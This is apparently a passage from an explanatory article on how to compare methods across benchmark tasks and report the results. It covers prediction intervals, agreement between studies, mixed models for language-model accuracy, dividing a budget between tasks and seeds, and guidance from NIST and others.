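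### Agreement is not accuracy on one task

Two studies can agree and still be a poor guide to a single task. Suppose A beats B on 70% of all tasks, as in the running example, and researchers use the Jaccard kernel to ask which method is best. With only two methods and no ties, the distance between two studies is √2 times the difference between A's win rates in them. For this kernel ε is √(2δ), so at δ = 0.05 the studies count as agreeing if the win rates differ by at most √0.05, or about 22 percentage points. Studies in which A wins 70% and 50% of the tasks would therefore agree. About 32 tasks per study are enough for a 95% chance of agreement, but a user who chooses A based on either study will have the worse method on 30% of new tasks.

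If the two studies included more tasks, their results would agree more closely, but the 30% would not change. High agreement between studies implies an accurate prediction for a single task only if results hardly vary between tasks, as in the arithmetic case.

Agreement can also be high because a benchmark is uninformative. Matteucci and Neumann found agreement close to 1 at every study size for some language-model tasks. They suggest this can happen when most models fail most subtasks, so that the models tie whichever subtasks the researchers choose. If every model scored zero on a benchmark, agreement would be perfect, but the results would not help anyone choose between the models.

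Both papers estimate agreement by resampling the tasks in an existing study. Matteucci and Neumann acknowledge that the estimates hold for new datasets only if the existing ones are representative.

### Accuracy on similar questions

NIST's distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy comes from *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). The report analyses the answers of 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions; BIG-Bench Hard, which tests reasoning; and Global-MMLU Lite, which tests knowledge in several languages.

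An analyst can estimate a language model's result on the next task with a *generalized linear mixed model*. In a simple version, the log-odds of a correct answer are the sum of a term for the language model's ability and a random term for the question's difficulty. The analyst fits these terms to repeated answers, then averages the predicted chance of success over the distribution of difficulty. The averaging matters because a language model's average accuracy can differ from its accuracy on a question of average difficulty. For example, if its log-odds are 2 on a question of average difficulty and difficulty has a standard deviation of 2, it answers that question correctly 88% of the time, but its average accuracy is only about 78%.

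NIST compares this approach with a common shortcut, which divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. The shortcut gives an interval that is too wide for accuracy on the benchmark's own questions, because it counts differences between questions as uncertainty even though the questions are fixed. For accuracy on similar questions, the shortcut is valid, and running each question more times can narrow the interval. On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model gave the narrowest intervals for this kind of accuracy, and its accuracy estimates were similar to those of the other methods. These narrower intervals depend on further assumptions, some of which researchers can check against the data.

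A mixed model also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The language models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one with logical arguments to judge as valid or invalid. On the table problems, results varied more between questions, but the models were more consistent on repeats of the same question. Adding questions would therefore help more for the table problems than for the logical arguments, while repeating questions would help less.

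The intervals describe average accuracy over many questions similar to those in the benchmark. They are useful to someone who will ask a model thousands of such questions, but they do not give the range of results on another kind of task. Even within GPQA-Diamond, the 22 models did especially badly on chemistry questions, so a chemist should probably expect lower accuracy than the overall average. A model that answers science questions well may also be poor at booking flights, and testing it on more science questions would not show this. Intervals that cover new kinds of task would require data from many kinds of task and a statistical model with a separate term for how much performance varies between them.

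### When the target is unlike the benchmark

The four approaches predict different things and need different amounts of data:

| Approach | What it predicts | Tasks needed | If the target is not exchangeable with the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian comparison (Corani and colleagues) | Which of two methods will be better on the next task, or whether they will be practically equal | No fixed minimum, but with very few the prior dominates | The probabilities may be wrong in either direction |
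| Rank intervals (Neuhof and Benjamini) | One method's rank on the next task | At least 49 for 95% coverage with α₁ = 1% | The guarantee no longer applies |
| Agreement between studies (Matteucci and colleagues) | Whether another study of the same size would give similar results | From 1 to 65 in the four cases above | Two studies may agree with each other and both mislead the user |
| Mixed models (Keller and colleagues) | Average accuracy on similar questions | Many questions, which can all come from one benchmark | The estimate may not apply, especially to a new kind of task |

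None of these approaches can use the benchmark results alone to detect that a target is unusual. The Bayesian model's heavy tails allow for an occasional extreme dataset, but not for a target from a population where B is usually better. A user whose standard method has just failed would get the same probabilities and intervals as any other user.

Predictions can also fail for a particular kind of task in the population. Suppose 10% of the tasks are of the user's kind. An interval with 95% coverage misses on at most 5% of all tasks, but all of those misses could be on the user's kind, so the interval could be wrong for half of such tasks. A 45% guarantee is much weaker because it allows misses on up to 55% of tasks. Intervals could miss on all 13 regression datasets among TabArena's 51 datasets and still satisfy it.

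A user can reduce this risk by analysing only tasks like the target, though this leaves fewer tasks to analyse. Neuhof and Benjamini did this for 18 tree-based models on TabArena's 13 regression datasets and found that versions of CatBoost, LightGBM and XGBoost consistently ranked highest. With 13 tasks and α₁ at 1%, the highest possible guarantee is about 85%. The guarantee remains valid if the user selects tasks using knowledge of the subject, such as knowing that the target is a regression problem. A user who selects tasks after seeing which methods did well on each needs separate data for the selection and for the intervals.

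## How to design and report a comparison for users with new tasks

Users can calculate a prediction interval or test a rule for choosing methods only if the researchers publish more than an average. Most of the extra information comes from runs that the researchers have already made, but they have to take some steps before the first run. In order, the steps are:

| What the researchers do | What it lets a reader decide |
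|---|---|
| 1. Name the task population and explain how they chose the tasks | Whether the reader's own task belongs to it |
| 2. Fix the averaging rule before the first run | Whether the winner might owe its place to a rule picked afterwards |
| 3. Keep some tasks out of method development | Whether the lead is likely to hold on unfamiliar tasks |
| 4. Publish the score for every method, task and seed | Which method did best on the tasks most like the reader's own |
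| 5. Report seed noise and between-task spread separately | Whether more seeds or more tasks would make the comparison clearer |
| 6. Give the average difference with its confidence interval | Which method to use across many tasks |
| 7. Give the prediction interval for the next task | How much one user might gain or lose |
| 8. Give the share of tasks that each method wins | Which method is more likely to come first |
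| 9. Give the leave-one-task-out regret | How much a user loses by trusting the average |

### Before the first run

Researchers should state what counts as a task and where the tasks come from. If they describe the task population as "collections of 1,000 to 50,000 customer e-mails in English, from companies that sort their mail by topic", a reader with 300 e-mails, or with medical notes, can see that the results may not apply. "Ten text datasets" is too vague for that. Researchers should also list any tasks they considered and dropped, with the reasons. If more tasks qualify than they can run, they can list all of them and draw the benchmark at random from the list.

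A prediction interval for the next task and a claim that A is better in general both assume a link between the benchmark and other tasks. Few benchmarks are random samples, so a critic may say that the interval has no clear meaning, but leaving it out only makes the assumption harder to notice.

Researchers can also check how much their conclusion depends on the mix of tasks. In the running example, A wins the first seven tasks by an average of 3.4 points and loses the last three by an average of 1.3. If tasks like the last three made up half of the population instead of 30%, A would still lead by about 1.0 point. B would have the better average only if they made up more than about 72%. This check covers only mixtures of the kinds of task in the benchmark. For a target unlike any of them, the critic is right, and the user needs to test the methods on the target itself.

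The averaging rule should specify the measure of performance, any rescaling, the weight of each task, and what to do when a run fails. Without a fixed rule, researchers could choose the rule that favours their method. In Henderson and colleagues' robot experiments, for example, DDPG has the higher average reward, but TRPO does better after rescaling.

The usual safeguard is *preregistration*, which means settling a study's methods and aims before collecting data. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), a guide from government institutes in nine countries and the European Union, lists preregistration as a best practice. Evaluators draft and approve their report of the results before setting up the model for testing. Researchers comparing two methods could do the same by writing the results paragraph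 with blanks for the numbers.

The guide also recommends dividing a benchmark's questions into three sets: two to five questions for exploring, 70–80% for adjusting prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score only. It describes tuning on the questions used for the final score as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work.

That division supports a claim about further questions of the same kind. For a claim about new tasks, developers need to hold out whole tasks, along with any near-copies of them. But 20–30% of ten tasks is only two or three, and according to the guide, the number of items in a set usually matters more than the percentage. With three tasks and the same noise and spread as in the running example, the 95% prediction interval would extend about 13 points either side of the average. A team with ten tasks would therefore do better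 to develop its method on other tasks, such as an older public benchmark, and keep all ten for the final comparison.

A method can do worse on new tasks even if nobody tuned it to the old ones. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss the example of the rebuilt ImageNet test. Models were less accurate on it than on the original, but the drop was smaller for newer, more accurate models. If years of tuning to the original test had caused the drop, it should have been at least as large for newer models. The researchers who rebuilt the test attributed the drop to subtle differences in how they had collected the new images. Researchers should therefore describe exactly how they collected their tasks, so that others can add comparable ones.

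### Dividing a budget between tasks and seeds

Suppose it costs c_task to obtain and prepare a task, and c_run to run both methods on it once. A benchmark with T tasks and S seeds per task then costs T(c_task + S × c_run). With a budget of C, the researchers can afford C / (c_task + S × c_run) tasks. Substituting this for T in the variance of the estimated population average, τ²/T + σ²/(TS), gives

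variance = (τ² + σ²/S)(c_task + S × c_run) / C

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms, two of which do not contain S. The other two are τ² × c_run × S, which grows with the number of seeds, and σ² × c_task / S, which shrinks. The product of these two terms is the same for every S, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. Solving for S gives the best number of seeds per task:

S = (σ/τ)√(c_task/c_run)

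In the running example, σ is 2 and τ is 2.56. If preparing a task costs ten times as much as a pair of runs, the best number of seeds per task is (2/2.56)√10, or about 2.5. The budget C does not appear in the formula, so a team with more money should add more tasks and keep the number of seeds per task the same.

The original design, with ten tasks and five seeds, costs as much as 150 pairs of runs. This is what the same budget buys with other numbers of seeds, rounding down to whole tasks:

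| Seeds per task | Tasks | 95% half-width, population average (points) | 95% half-width, true difference on the next task (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 2.0 | 5.9 |
| 2 | 12 | 1.9 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 11 | 1.9 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 10 | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 7 | 2.4 | 6.7 |
| 20 | 5 | 3.2 | 7.8 |

Using anywhere from one to five seeds per task makes little difference to the interval for the average, but using twenty seeds on five tasks would widen it by about two thirds. One seed per task seems almost as good as two, but the researchers could not then separate seed noise from the spread between tasks, so they should repeat the runs on at least some tasks.

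Researchers do not know σ and τ before they start, but a rough estimate from a small pilot study is enough. In this example, using half or twice the best number of seeds raises the variance by only about 8%.

Costs differ widely between fields. If the tasks are public datasets ready to download, c_task is close to zero, and the budget is best spent on as many tasks as possible, with one or two seeds each. If experts need weeks to build each task, so that c_task is 100 times c_run, the best number of seeds per task is about eight. A cheap task is less valuable if it closely resembles one already in the benchmark, because only independent tasks count in the formula.

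The formula already includes the cost of extra tasks, which researchers often raise as an objection. A team that had planned ten or twenty seeds can pay for more tasks by running fewer seeds. Some teams still can't afford enough tasks however they divide the money, because halving the standard error of the average takes four times the budget. No budget could bring the half-width of the interval for the true difference on the next task below about 5 points, because real differences between tasks account for that much.

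The formula is for estimating the average over a population of tasks. If only the benchmark's own tasks matter, extra tasks don't help, and the whole budget should go to running more seeds.

### Publishing the scores

The simplest way to publish the scores is in a file with one row per run, listing the task, its source, the method, the seed, the settings, the date and the score. Readers can then leave out tasks unlike their own, reweight the rest, or compare a different pair of methods.

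Readers can rarely recreate such a file by repeating the experiments. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 85 papers from two software engineering conferences. Of the 18 that used OpenAI models and supplied code or data, only five were complete enough to run, and none of those fully reproduced the original results. Baltes and colleagues also point out that companies change commercial models without changing the version name. A later run may therefore test a different model, so the file should include the date.

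Scores from each run show whether a model's failures are consistent or unpredictable. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that two AI models can have the same accuracy even though one always fails on the same tasks and the other fails unpredictably. Suppose both succeed in 70% of attempts. Trying again does not help with the first model. If the second has a 70% chance on every task, it will succeed at least once in two independent attempts 91% of the time. A user who can recognize a correct result is better off with the second. The Princeton researchers ran each task five times in their study of 14 models, and they recommend publishing the variance across runs for each task.

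When seed noise is large, it may be worth training the chosen method several times and keeping the version that does best on separate validation data. When between-task spread is large, it is more useful to try both methods on the target task.

The spread also needs an interval, because ten tasks give only a rough estimate of it. If the differences are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the standard deviation of the ten task means is about 1.9 to 4.9 points. Subtracting the seed noise as before gives a range of about 1.6 to 4.9 points for τ, whose estimate is 2.56.

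### A results paragraph for the running example

Many papers would report only that "A beats B by 2.0 points". Suppose the ten tasks are collections of customer e-mails. A fuller paragraph might read:

> The benchmark contains e-mails from ten companies, chosen at random from 60 that volunteered. Nobody used these e-mails to develop either method. The plan, published before the first run, gives each company equal weight. With five seeds per company, A is more accurate than B by 2.0 percentage points on average. The 95% confidence interval is 1.4 to 2.6 for these ten companies and 0.1 to 3.9 for all similar companies. The difference between A and B has a standard deviation of 2.6 points between companies (95% interval 1.6 to 4.9) and 2.0 points between seeds. A is more accurate at seven companies and B at three, so the share of similar companies where A is more accurate could be from 35% to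 93%. At one more similar company, with five seeds, the difference should lie between −4.4 and +8.4 points (95% prediction interval), and B has about one chance in four of doing better. When each company is left out in turn, A always has the higher average on the other nine. Choosing A for the company left out gives an average regret of 0.4 points and a maximum of 2.0. The intervals for the standard deviation between companies and for the next company assume normally distributed differences. The supplement contains all 100 scores.

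The two versions support different claims:

| Claim | "A beats B by 2.0 points" | The full paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| A did better on average at these ten companies | Yes, but perhaps by luck | Yes, and seed noise is an unlikely explanation |
| A is better on average at similar companies | Not shown | Yes, but only just |
| A is the better choice for a similar company that knows nothing else | A reasonable guess | Yes, if it wants the highest expected accuracy |
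| A will do better at the next company | Not shown | Not shown, but there is about a 75% chance |
| A will work better on hospital records | Not shown | Not shown |

The range from −4.4 to +8.4 is wide mainly because A's advantage varies from company to company. Omitting the range from a paper hides this uncertainty from readers without reducing it. Users can make a decision even when the range includes zero. A company choosing between A and B for the first time should still pick A. A company that already uses B might switch only if A's advantage is more than 1 point, and the chance of that is 64% by the earlier calculation.

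The complaint is justified, though, when there are very few tasks. An interval of 13 points either side, computed from three tasks, shows little except that three tasks are too few. Researchers can instead list the three differences and state that these differences do not support a forecast.

Researchers can still give a single ranking to readers who want one, using the averaging rule they fixed in advance, and add a column showing each method's chance of beating the leader on a new task. In the running example, B would be second, with 25% in that column. A leaderboard could also let users rerank the methods on the tasks most like their own, although a ranking from only a few tasks would be less certain.

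Many readers will still choose the method in the first row and ignore the extra column, and a better table can't do much to prevent this. It matters most for a user with one unusual task.

### What existing guidance covers

NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. It is voluntary and meant mainly for technical staff who evaluate language models and AI agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. NIST had apparently not published a final version by early December.

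According to the Princeton University comment, the draft identifies two sources of variation in a score: randomness in the model's answers and the choice of test items from a larger imagined set. If each question is treated as a task, these correspond to seed noise and between-task spread. The draft also warns that changes in the prompt or test environment may add variation that the analysis leaves out. It suggests reporting results for individual items as well as totals, and advises evaluators to qualify their claims.

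An interval that allows for both sources of uncertainty, as in NIST's AI 800-3, applies to average accuracy on similar questions, but not to a different kind of task. The Princeton researchers propose also measuring consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. By predictability they mean whether an agent can tell when it is likely to fail, not whether a user can forecast its performance on a new task.

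The International Network's guide builds on the NIST draft. It advises evaluators to choose varied test items, so that quirks the items share are less likely to affect the result, and to test models under conditions close to real use. Both practices make it more reasonable to apply the results to a new task. The guide also calls for standard errors or intervals, but it does not cover how to interpret results, so evaluators who follow it may produce the right data without telling users what to conclude about their next task.

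Baltes and colleagues give eight guidelines for software engineering researchers who use language models, distinguishing what researchers must do from what they should do. In the guideline on baselines, benchmarks and metrics, they ask for established benchmarks, comparison with traditional methods and, where applicable, statistical inference. Another guideline covers limitations and ways to reduce them. None of the eight is specifically about predicting results on a new task.

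Established benchmarks make studies easier to compare, but many are *convenience samples*, made up of tasks chosen because they are easy to get. For example, public code repositories are much easier to collect than private company code. A statistical test on public repositories can be correct for similar repositories and still mislead a company with private code. In their statement of limitations, researchers could name the kinds of task they could not obtain. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), on language model benchmarks, likewise recommends building representative datasets and acknowledging the limits of reused ones.

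Of these sources, Freiesleben and Zezulka deal most directly with the step from a benchmark to other tasks. They treat it as an argument that researchers make in four stages:

1. State the conclusion they want to draw.
2. List the conditions under which it would follow from the scores.
3. Gather evidence for and against each condition.
4. Narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

The conditions for drawing a conclusion from a benchmark depend on how far the new task is from it. A conclusion about more data of the same kind (generalization) is safe if the test data are independent of the models, randomly sampled and numerous enough. A conclusion about other benchmarks (extrapolation) also requires performance to be similar across related problems and the scores to be informative about other measures of success.

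They apply this to ImageNet and limit the conclusion to rankings rather than scores. In one study they cite, researchers trained six well-known learning algorithms on ImageNot, a new collection of images, and found gains similar to those on ImageNet. But when other researchers scored ImageNet models against expert labels that allow several correct answers per image, the differences between the models shrank. So even when a ranking carries over, a user deciding whether a better model is worth its price can't assume its lead will be as large.

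"The Benchmarking Epistemology" does not say how similar performance has to be for extrapolation to succeed. The between-task spread and the prediction interval quantify this when the benchmark includes the related problems. In the running example, stage 4 would narrow "A will do better on the next task" to "A has about a 75% chance of doing better on a task from the same population".

A user whose task lies outside that population has to test the methods directly. NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026) describes a four-stage method for organizations to design tests around their own objectives. If organizations published their scores from such tests, researchers could add tasks from real use to their benchmarks, including kinds missing from public collections.
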